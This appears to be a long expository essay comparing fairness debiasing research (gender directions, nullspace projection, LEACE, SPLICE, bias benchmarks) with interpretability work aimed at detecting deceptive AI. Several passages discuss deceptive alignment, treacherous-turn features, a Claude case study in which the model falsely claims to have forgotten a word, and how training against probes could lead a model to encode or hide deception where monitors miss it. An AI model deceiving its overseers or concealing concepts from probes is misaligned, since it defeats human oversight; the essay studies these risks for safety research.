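Here R is the activation, v is the harmfulness direction, and the sign is +1 or −1. The model refused 83% of harmful requests, up from 16%, and still followed 92% of harmless ones, down from 98%.

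### One recipe for honesty, power-seeking and bias

Zou and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wanted a general way to "read and control an AI's 'mind'". Their method is similar to the one Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to ten word pairs, but it uses activations and pairs of prompts, such as one that tells the model to be honest and one that tells it to be dishonest. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

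The table gives results for the version of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot with 13 billion parameters.

| Target | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Correct answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions | 35.9% | 54.0% |
| Power-seeking | Power score, averaged over 30 text-based games | 105.4 | 99.9 |
| Immorality | Immorality score in the same games | 96.6 | 92.4 |
| Bias | Patients described as women in invented cases of sarcoidosis | 97% | 55% |
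| Bias | Patients described as Black women in the same cases | 60% | 13% |

The researchers applied the change in different ways. For honesty, they recalculated the difference for every question. For the games, they trained a small add-on to imitate the shift, and the model's average game reward did not fall. For bias, they subtracted a fixed direction. The method therefore combines one way of finding directions with several ways of using them, and its effects range from large to modest.

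The sarcoidosis example comes from earlier research, in which GPT-4 nearly always described a Black woman when asked to invent a typical patient with this inflammatory disease. Zou and colleagues found their bias direction using pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped statements about race. Subtracting it also brought the share of women close to half, and in a separate example it stopped the model from assuming that "she" referred to the nurse. They took this as a sign of "a more unified representation of bias".

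To an alignment researcher this is good news, since one control works on several problems. A researcher who asks who is harmed and how, as Blodgett and colleagues do, would want to know more, because racism and sexism have different histories and victims. A single direction that affects both might represent something as general as "this text is about stereotypes". The experiment also shows that the share of Black women in the invented cases can be lowered, but the right share depends on who gets the disease and can't be determined from the model's geometry.

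Zou and colleagues' work on bias also raised an everyday version of the worry about deception, in which a model looks fair under ordinary questioning but isn't, even without scheming. After safety training, Llama 2 tended to give cautious stock replies to questions that might involve bias, but adding "Answer as succinctly as possible" could be enough to produce a biased answer. Zou and colleagues asked whether the training had eliminated the bias or only concealed it. Gonen and Goldberg had raised much the same question about debiased word embeddings.

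Their claims about deception go further than their evidence. In a checklist on existential risk at the end of the paper, they write that the work gives researchers "traction on deceptive alignment". The models in the experiments lied because a prompt told them to or gave them a reason to, and none was known to have a hidden goal. The paper also reports that the immorality gauge flagged the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues concede that the gauge may not reliably track intent, if the model has any.

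### Slurs and treacherous turns on one list

Zou and colleagues had to choose in advance which concepts to look for. Sparse autoencoders don't require this, which matters if the danger is one nobody has thought of. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product at the time. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

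They searched for features that seemed relevant to safety and published a list. It includes features for security holes in code, racist slurs, gender bias, flattery, biological weapons, secrecy, "biding time", and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until they are strong enough to betray the others. They also list related work on such directions, starting with research on bias by Bolukbasi and colleagues. They count a feature as "safety-relevant" if it could plausibly lead to harm, so features for slurs and treacherous turns both qualify.

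Templeton and colleagues then clamped individual features, holding each at a chosen value while the model ran. One feature is active on text about gender gaps in professions, such as the ratio of female to male nurses. Normally, when asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and", Claude offered some sentences with "she" and some with "he". With the feature at five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote that a feminine pronoun is typical, gave only feminine examples and added that nursing has historically been a female profession. They call this feature "gender bias awareness", yet turning it up made the completions more stereotyped. It seems to represent the topic of gendered jobs rather than any objection to them.

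When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They found this unnerving, but point out that it does not mean Claude would write such things in normal use, because the clamping forces behavior that its training strongly discourages.

Their case study of deception is much milder. They told Claude to forget a word, which a model of this type cannot do while the word is still in its text, and Claude replied that it had forgotten. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty had a similar effect. Nobody had predicted that the conflict feature would matter, and Templeton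 and colleagues cite it as a reason to search for features without using labels. But they already knew the true answer, and an overseer could have caught the falsehood by reading the reply.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* lists features that are plausibly useful for safety, but it states that it has not shown any of them to be actually useful. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a feature after the texts that activate it most strongly gives "a false sense of security". For example, the feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. If a deception feature were misnamed in the same way, an overseer who relied on it could mistake a dishonest model for an honest one.

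### SHIFT: gender as a test variable

To test whether such features help with oversight, researchers need a problem in which a model can be right for the wrong reason and someone can check whether it is. Marks, Rager and colleagues found one in fairness research for *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had built to study bias in occupation classification and presented at a leading fairness conference in 2019. De-Arteaga's team included Hanna Wallach, a co-author of *Language (Technology) is Power*, and Adam Kalai, who had worked with Bolukbasi.

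Marks and colleagues made two sets of biographies, keeping only professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier can get every label right by detecting gender alone. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The task is to produce a classifier that recognises professions in the balanced set after training only on the ambiguous set.

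They first trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The classifier mostly learned gender. On the balanced set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female.

Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by finding out which sparse autoencoder features the classifier depends on. For each feature, they estimated

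effect = m(x, with the feature set to 0) − m(x)

where x is a biography from the ambiguous set and m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they approximated the effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. This left 67 features.

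Next, they interpreted each of the 67 features by hand, looking at the passages in a large general text collection that activated it most strongly and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 to be irrelevant to the task, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies.

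The published accuracies also reveal how the classifier treated people who fit the pattern and people who did not. Let a be its accuracy on the professions of male professors and female nurses, and c its accuracy on those of female professors and male nurses. All four groups are the same size, and for a female professor or a male nurse the right profession always counts as the wrong gender. So

profession accuracy = (a + c) / 2

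gender accuracy = (a + 1 − c) / 2

and solving for a and c gives the last two columns of the table.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male professors, female nurses (a) | Female professors, male nurses (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

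A gender accuracy of 50% means that the answers predict gender no better than chance. After retraining, SHIFT came close to that and matched the overall profession accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, although its labelled training data included no female professors or male nurses.

Marks and colleagues got the same profession accuracy, 88.5%, whether they removed the features people had judged by hand or used the balanced set to identify and remove the 55 features most responsible for gender accuracy. They gave up on judging single neurons by hand because almost none were interpretable. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose 55 neurons to remove, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

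Marks and colleagues were more interested in how advanced models are trained than in helping female professors. They cite the concern that, when people train such models on human feedback, "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" may predict the training reward equally well. In the experiment, gender stands in for approval and profession for desirable behaviour. As with models A and B, the labels cannot separate the two, so a person has to look at how the classifier reaches its answers. Most existing methods for removing an unwanted signal need some labelled examples in which that signal leads to the wrong answer, but an overseer who could label such examples would have little need for interpretability.

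Other researchers soon adopted the task as a benchmark. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used it to test autoencoders specialised for rare concepts and reported a 1.7% gain in profession accuracy. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used three language models to test a faster way of finding the features. It calls gender a "spurious semantic concept" and reports "gender leakage", for which the best score is 50.

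### From gender to deception

SHIFT gives evidence that people can find and remove an unwanted signal without labels that expose it. Deception is harder for several reasons, the most obvious being that gender came with labels. Marks and colleagues chose features without using the balanced set, but they needed it to show that their choices had worked, and nobody has a balanced set of honest and deceptive answers from a superhuman model.

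Gender is also easy to recognise. If a feature responds to women's names or promotes the word "himself", anyone can see what it is about. Suppose instead that model B depends on a feature for "what a careful person would believe", where model A has one for "true". The passages that activate these two features most strongly would be nearly the same, because careful people believe mostly true things. A person with a list of 67 features might have no idea which to remove. The vault may be an easier case, since a feature concerned with the camera would look suspicious. (Attempts to find a direction for truth itself have a literature of their own.)

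Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, show that even gender can be ambiguous in this way. They imagine a system in which one neuron makes the doctor male when "The doctor lost a stethoscope" is translated into Spanish. In the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might respond to doctors, which would be bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. Telling which requires sentences unlike the training data. The general text collection that Marks and colleagues used to interpret features presumably mentions many women who are professors, which would have helped them separate gender from profession. An overseer may have no comparable collection for deceptive AI systems.

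The method can also miss things, because autoencoders don't capture all the variation in a model's activations. Those in the SHIFT experiment left 1% to 15% of it unexplained, and those for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35%. For a biography classifier, a gender accuracy of 52% is close enough to the 50% expected by chance. But if a model's deception depended on the unexplained part, an overseer could remove every suspicious feature and still have a deceptive model.

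Alignment researchers have a good reply to all this. Nobody should trust a method on deception because it works on gender, but a method that fails on gender, where anyone can check, is unlikely to succeed on deception. The neurons show that the test can rule something out. Easy cases are useful for the same reason that a pilot practises in a simulator, and no one takes the simulator for a flight. By the same logic, ARC's *AlgZoo* offers models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as challenges for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center.)

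The reply holds only if researchers go on to harder cases. A 2026 paper still uses the same biographies as its benchmark. Its method needs fewer features and less computing time, but is not much closer to handling problems without labels.

### What drops out when gender is a convenient variable

Gender suits these experiments because it is familiar, leaves obvious traces in text and comes with two labels. Dev and colleagues (2021) objected to technology that treats gender as binary, and their objection applies to SHIFT, though they were not discussing it. A classifier could score a perfect 50% on "gender leakage" and still misclassify the biographies of non-binary people, whom neither set identifies.

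The experiment also harms nobody. De-Arteaga and colleagues described occupation classification as a high-stakes setting. In a recruiting tool, an accuracy of 24.5% on female professors and male nurses would be a serious allocational harm. In the SHIFT experiment, the same number measures poor generalisation. The benchmark does report "worst-group accuracy", the lowest of the four group accuracies. With the 55 features removed, it was 76.0%. Since female professors and male nurses averaged 84.5%, one of those groups must have been at 76% and the other at about 93%. Which group had the lower accuracy hardly matters for testing a method, but it would matter a great deal to a woman applying for a professorship.

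Calling a feature "spurious" treats it as irrelevant by definition, but fairness researchers argue about which features are irrelevant. Gender is irrelevant to whether someone is a professor, but a biography might mention a women's college or research on childbirth, and someone has to judge whether a feature for such things is about gender or about the job. Marks and colleagues made 67 such judgments themselves, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues decided which words could stay gendered. Blodgett and colleagues would want the people affected to have a say in these decisions.

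None of this is a flaw in SHIFT as a test of oversight, but it becomes a problem if people cite the accuracy figures as progress on fairness. The figures show that a person can make a tiny model ignore a signal the person considers irrelevant. They don't show whether editing a direction or a feature reduces bias in real use, which separate experiments address.

### Doubts within the programme

By 2026, some of the sharpest criticism came from interpretability researchers themselves. Orgad and colleagues think alignment will need interpretability in the long run, but they report growing concern that much of the work has had no practical effect. Developers still align models mainly by fine-tuning them and choosing their training data. In one benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability,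 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who flagged them as not actionable enough. Most methods also require access to a model's weights, which the companies with the most powerful models often keep private.

Orgad and colleagues also cite successes, including Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a 2025 safety audit of Claude. This is close to the use proposed in the oversight argument, since the developer examined its own model for problems that the model's answers might not reveal.

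Lee, Liu and colleagues are less confident in the features. Changing one often affects several behaviours, and the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case, a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee, Liu and colleagues want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict failures before anyone observes them. Templeton and colleagues had similarly hoped in 2024 that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" for models that look safe in training. They added that this requires the analysis to hold up on inputs unlike those used to develop it.

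Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals must rest at least partly on behaviour to convince other people. It might be enough for researchers to read an AI system's internal reasoning, find it malign, and use the malign parts to predict what the system did. SHIFT meets this standard because researchers can use the balanced biographies to check whether they understood the classifier. But if a model behaves well until no one can stop it, the behaviour that would confirm a reading of its internals is what its overseers are trying to prevent.

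## Does removing a direction remove the bias?

Fairness researchers could repair a model by deleting its gender direction, and alignment researchers could make one safer by deleting a deception direction, if doing so actually removes the stereotype or the deception. Fairness researchers ran an early and thorough test on word embeddings that two teams had already debiased, and the result was discouraging.

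### Words that stay together

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) compared word embeddings before and after two kinds of debiasing. One was the neutralize-and-equalize method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. The other, GN-GloVe, trains new embeddings that put most of the gender information in a single number in each word's vector, which users can then drop. Both methods are evaluated by how closely words align with the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and both work very well by that measure.

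Gonen and Goldberg excluded words that are gendered by meaning, such as "mother". From the remaining words, they took the 500 that had leaned most towards "he" in the original embeddings and the 500 that had leaned most towards "she", and used a standard algorithm to sort them into two clusters by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested how well it predicted which way the other 4,000 had originally leaned. Guessing would score about 50% on either test.

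| Test | Neutralize and equalize: before | After | GN-GloVe: ordinary GloVe | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match the original lean | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Each word has three numbers. The first is its gender component, positive for female. The second is positive for jobs at a desk or bedside and negative for jobs at sea. The third is unrelated to gender.

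| | Original | After neutralizing | After removing the second number too |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0.6) |
| skipper | (−0.6, −0.48, 0.64) | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0, 0.8) |

Neutralizing lowers the similarity between "nurse" and "receptionist" only from 0.97 to 0.96, and raises the similarity between "nurse" and "captain" only from −0.54 to −0.28. Every word keeps its nearest neighbour, and readers can still tell from the sign of the "nurse" and "captain" similarity which words were associated with women before neutralizing.

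The real embeddings behave much the same way. After neutralizing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Across a list of professions, the original gender lean correlated at 0.75 with the number of male-leaning words among a profession's neighbours before debiasing, and still at 0.61 afterwards. Men's and women's names also kept their different associations with career and family words, with mathematics and arts words, and with science and arts words, though the last difference only just remained.

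Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They consider stereotyped analogies "party tricks" and worry more about a CV classifier that learns to favour men from implicitly gendered words, which it can do even after debiasing has removed the gender direction.

However, they did not build one, and the clusters alone are evidence only that gender remains readable. Some of the grouping may also come from ordinary meaning rather than stereotype, since the words that leaned most towards "she" included "bra" and "breastfeeding".

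### Removing directions until a probe fails

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, including Gonen and Goldberg, responded in *Null It Out* (2020) by using classifiers to find the directions that people had missed. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until a new classifier does no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues used the same procedure to erase grammatical information from BERT.

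In the invented example, a classifier trained on the neutralized vectors would rely on the second number, so the next round would delete it. Deleting it would remove gender but also make "nurse" and "captain" the same vector (last column of the table), because the number that distinguished a bedside from a ship also predicted gender.

Removal did less damage to real embeddings, which have hundreds of numbers each. After 35 rounds of removal on GloVe, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and clusters no longer matched gender. The three associations with men's and women's names were no longer significant. The correlation between the embeddings' word similarities and people's judgments rose from 0.37 to 0.49. Removing ten directions learned from data lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten taken from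 word pairs such as "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%.

A more flexible classifier, a small neural network, still recovered gender from the final vectors with 85% accuracy. The correlation between a profession's original gender bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the method on Bias in Bios, the collection from which the SHIFT experiment took its professors and nurses. They trained a classifier to recognise 28 professions and measured its bias by the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of people in a profession whom the classifier places in it:

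gap = √[(1/|C|) × Σ (TPR for women in y − TPR for men in y)²]

where the sum runs over all professions y in the set C. With biographies represented by BERT, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 after the removal of 300 directions, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

The same experiments are evidence against the obvious alternative of deleting gendered words. With a simpler representation based on word embeddings, the female–male gap in a profession had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in it. The correlation was still 0.71 when De-Arteaga and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the biographies, whereas nullspace projection lowered it to 0.43 with every name and pronoun left in.

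Removing fewer than thirty-five directions can hide gender from a linear classifier. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection from removing one direction, the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, while disturbing the remaining space less. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) also found that one well-chosen direction was enough. Removing thirty-five directions did give better scores on the association test, so hiding gender from a linear classifier is not the same as weakening stereotypes.

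### Equal averages

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives the mathematical reason why removing one direction can be enough. It proves that linear classifiers cannot learn a person's gender from a set of vectors if and only if the average vector for women equals the average vector for men. Here, "cannot learn" means that the best linear classifier has no lower loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises, than one that ignores the vectors and always gives the same answer. The theorem covers every convex (bowl-shaped) loss, including the usual ones for linear probes.

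For a linear classifier with a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as high as it would be if every member sat at the group's average. If women and men have the same average, giving everyone the score at that average therefore works at least as well as using the classifier. If the averages differ, tilting the classifier slightly along the difference lowers the most commonly used loss function, so the classifier can learn something about gender.

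Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit that does so while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, P picks out the part that varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two groups and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

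r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two group averages. The fraction is a single number, so the edit only ever moves a vector along δ.

LEACE differs from ordinary erasure in where it puts the vector. Suppose μ is (0, 0), women and men differ on average only in the first of two numbers, and the best linear guess for the first number is half the second. For the vector (5, 4), ordinary erasure gives (0, 4). LEACE gives (2, 4), because 2 is the best linear guess when the second number is 4. Both edits hide gender from a linear classifier, but LEACE keeps the normal relationship between the two numbers and moves the vector less.

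A smaller edit matters when researchers erase information to find out whether a model uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B, one of Meta's early language models, fitting each layer's edit after applying the previous ones. They then measured the model's prediction error in bits per byte. The error was normally 0.69, and erasing random directions didn't change it. LEACE raised it to 1.73, so the model depends heavily on this information. A cruder method that gives the same guarantee raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Using only the cruder method would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

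The guarantee covers only linear classifiers because an average doesn't show how points are arranged around it. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet multiplying the two numbers in each vector gives 1 for each woman and −1 for each man. (A line drawn by hand could classify three of the four correctly, since the theorem concerns loss and not accuracy, but a standard linear probe would not find it.) The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could in principle do this kind of multiplication.

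No known method hides a concept from all nonlinear classifiers. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, hid concepts from particular nonlinear classifiers, but others could still detect them. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the problem as still largely open. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it has no practical solution without detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

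### Equal overall, or equal within each profession

On the biographies, LEACE cut the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. This happened even though the new classifier was still linear and no linear classifier could predict gender from the erased vectors.

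A likely explanation is that LEACE equalises the averages for women and men across the whole dataset, whereas the gap is between women and men in the same profession. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses alone, so they trained each of their classifiers on people from a single profession.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this is more than an accident of one dataset. Suppose that 80% of the women in a collection are nurses and 20% are surgeons, and that the men are the other way round. Suppose also that female and male nurses have the same average vector n, and that female and male surgeons have the same average vector s. Then

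average for women = 0.8n + 0.2s

average for men = 0.2n + 0.8s

difference = 0.6(n − s)

The difference is zero only if n equals s, in which case a linear classifier cannot separate nurses from surgeons. So if gender and profession are correlated and the vectors still separate the professions, no edit can hide gender both overall and within each profession. An eraser that equalises the overall averages must separate women and men within the professions. If it does so equally in both, female nurses end up closer to the surgeons than male nurses do, by 60% of the nurse–surgeon distance.

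He and colleagues work on medical privacy, and their experiments use images, but the theorem applies to vectors from any source. They tested four vision models on 85 pairs of facial attributes, and in all four, LEACE left the sensitive attribute readable among images with the same task label. In chest X-rays, where having a chest tube is correlated with a particular diagnosis, an audit of all patients together found less information about the tube than the diagnosis alone would give, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Their variant, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages within each task label and recovers most of the task accuracy that LEACE loses.

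Fairness researchers therefore have to choose which kind of fairness they want, because the geometry doesn't determine it. Making a hiring tool equally favourable to men and women overall requires a different eraser from making it equally good at recognising qualified men and qualified women.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, approach the cost of erasure from the side of the task. Their method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to LEACE. If Σ_xz is the covariance of the vectors with gender and Σ_xy their covariance with profession, the edit P has to satisfy

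PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

so that it removes the linear trace of gender and leaves that of profession exactly as it was. By He and colleagues' theorem, gender must then remain readable within professions whenever the two are associated.

Holstege and colleagues proved that LEACE and SPLICE lead to identical predictions in one common situation, when someone retrains a linear classifier after the edit without the usual penalty on large weights. The choice between them matters when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it does when researchers edit a language model's activations to see how its answers change. In that case, SPLICE may be able to remove a stereotype while preserving grammatical gender.

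### From geometry to behaviour

All of these methods alter vectors, and their inventors mostly assumed that less biased vectors would make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no earlier research confirming this, so they tested it with hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020).

In one study, researchers made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, either by rebalancing the training text or by moving the word vectors closer together or further apart after training. They avoided projection methods because Gonen and Goldberg's results led them to expect only superficial changes. They ran Caliskan and colleagues' association test on each set of embeddings, then used the embeddings to train an application. One application identified whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer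 because she was screaming". The others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers measured how much more often each application made mistakes for one group than for another.

The association test was not a good guide, because more bias in the embeddings did not reliably mean more bias in the application. For pronouns, there was a moderate correlation with word2vec embeddings and none with fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, there was no overall correlation, and when the researchers looked at how many attacks the detector caught, the two ways of altering the embeddings gave opposite trends. Spanish showed no consistent relationship either.

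Even the unaltered embeddings gave conflicting results when the detector was trained on the same English tweets. With fastText, its precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hate speech) was 10 points higher for attacks on men than for attacks on women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Later work narrowed this finding but did not overturn it. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-ran the comparison using the same words to measure bias in the embeddings and in the applications. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns, but there was still little or none for hate speech. Even embeddings that scored zero on the association test produced a sizeable gap on pronouns. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that an internal measure that had tracked behaviour well no longer did so when computed on a different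 dataset (r² = 0.025). Internal measures therefore seem to predict behaviour best when they use nearly the same material as the application, which is also when it is easiest to test the application directly.

Editing the activations of a working chatbot is a more direct test, because the system being edited is the same one giving the answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 sparse autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, steering with each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Scores on a general knowledge test held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range. At extreme settings, the model sometimes became unusable.

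Within the useful range, steering changed the model's scores on BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out nine kinds of social bias. The feature called "gender bias awareness" increased bias, despite its name, as it had in the earlier work by Templeton and colleagues, where it made Claude's sentences about nurses more stereotyped. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature is not typically active on text about age.

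Other features had stranger side effects. Over the same range, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration raised it by 3.9%. The researchers had chosen features by the text that activates them, and concluded that this text is an unreliable guide to what a feature does when someone turns it up.

The study also found that a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. At a steering strength of 5, it cut the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, though the overall score fell by only about 3%. These results all come from multiple-choice questions with ten sampled answers each, so small differences mean little. In preliminary tests on political questions, changing the prompt gave about as much control as steering,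 with similar side effects.

Gains on one benchmark may also fail to carry over to another. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues built separate steering vectors for eight kinds of bias and tuned them on BBQ. Scores improved by an average of 12.8% on BBQ, 8.3% on a second benchmark and 1% on a third.

### Stereotypes and facts in the same neurons

A debiased model should still refer to a sister as "she". Caliskan and colleagues argued in 2016 that removing stereotypes would also remove facts, but they did not measure the damage. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) measures it in two modern language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B.

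Their benchmark has factual prompts, in which a word's meaning settles the gender ("The sister is nice, isn't…"), and stereotyped ones, in which only convention does ("The nurse is nice, isn't…"). For each type, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections in the network, that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's performance. The circuits overlapped heavily. One found using stereotyped prompts fully reproduced the model's performance at inferring gender from a pronoun.

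Veloso and Schütze then identified the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped predictions and set them to zero. The table gives the average probabilities for Llama.

| Neurons removed | Stereotyped prompts: expected gender | Stereotyped prompts: neutral word | Factual prompts: correct gender | Factual prompts: neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 63.6% | 10.0% | 90.1% | 2.0% |
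| 50 | 47.0% | 29.2% | 79.9% | 7.8% |

After the neurons were removed, the model more often said "they" or "person" on stereotyped prompts where it had previously assumed a gender. But it also got about one in ten factual prompts wrong, after getting all of them right before. A bias benchmark without factual questions would miss that loss. Veloso and Schütze therefore advise against relying on neuron removal alone.

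The removal reduced stereotyped answers by 21 percentage points and factual ones by 12, so the two are partly separable, even if they are "severely entangled". Setting whole neurons to zero is less precise than LEACE or SPLICE. A more precise edit might do better, and the benchmark makes it possible to check.

### When a probe finds nothing

Studies of erasure usually present a chance-level probe as proof that the concept is gone. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows how easily a probe can fail for other reasons. Hai and Li tested six language models for gender, race, religion and age. They measured each probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

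When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "he" or "she", the probes scored 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only three sentences in ten contained one, the same kind of probe scored between 0.67 and 0.73. The models had not changed. If a fraction α of the texts carry a marker and the probe reads markers perfectly, it ranks a pair correctly whenever at least one of the two texts has one, and otherwise it guesses. The highest possible score is therefore

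AUC = ½ + α(2 − α)/2

which is 0.755 for α = 0.3. With 300 sentences of which fewer than about one in twenty are marked, even a very good probe will usually look like chance. Hai and Li argue that an auditor should then report the test as "underpowered", not the model as "unbiased". More flexible probes did not help, because unmarked sentences simply lack the information.

Hai and Li gave the unmarked sentences random labels, so by design there was no pattern in the labels for a probe to find. But some of those sentences mentioned professions, and the researchers also tested whether the models treated them as gendered. A probe trained only on sentences with explicit markers separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female professions with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. A probe trained on the profession sentences themselves scored 1.000, but there were only 16 professions, so it may have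 learned them one by one. The transfer from "he" and "she" to professions is better evidence that a model can encode gender in a sentence with no gendered words, as one would expect from Gonen and Goldberg's clusters.

### What a safety claim would need

If a developer deletes a deception direction from a model and the probe no longer detects deception, the model may still encode it in other ways. Neutralized word embeddings passed the equivalent test in 2016, but their gender clusters survived. The developer should at least train new probes on the edited activations, including nonlinear ones, and test them separately on each kind of task. The developer also needs enough known cases of deception to treat a probe's failure as evidence that the information is gone, and such cases are much harder to collect than sentences about women.

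Gender was also an easy case, because nothing in the training of word embeddings rewarded hiding it. It survived simply because many words are correlated with it. Belrose and colleagues say that a network trained with a concept continually erased might learn to store it in a nonlinear form that the eraser misses. In the worst case, they add, the concept could be encrypted in the activations, so that no practical method would extract it. Developers who keep training a model against a deception probe may be creating the same kind of pressure to hide a concept.

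Some alignment researchers have drawn a similar lesson about their own tests. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post about the method of Marks and colleagues, argues that the biography task is too simple to validate the method. The features that SHIFT removes respond largely to particular tokens, such as "she", and researchers don't expect a deceptive model to mark its lies with such obvious words.

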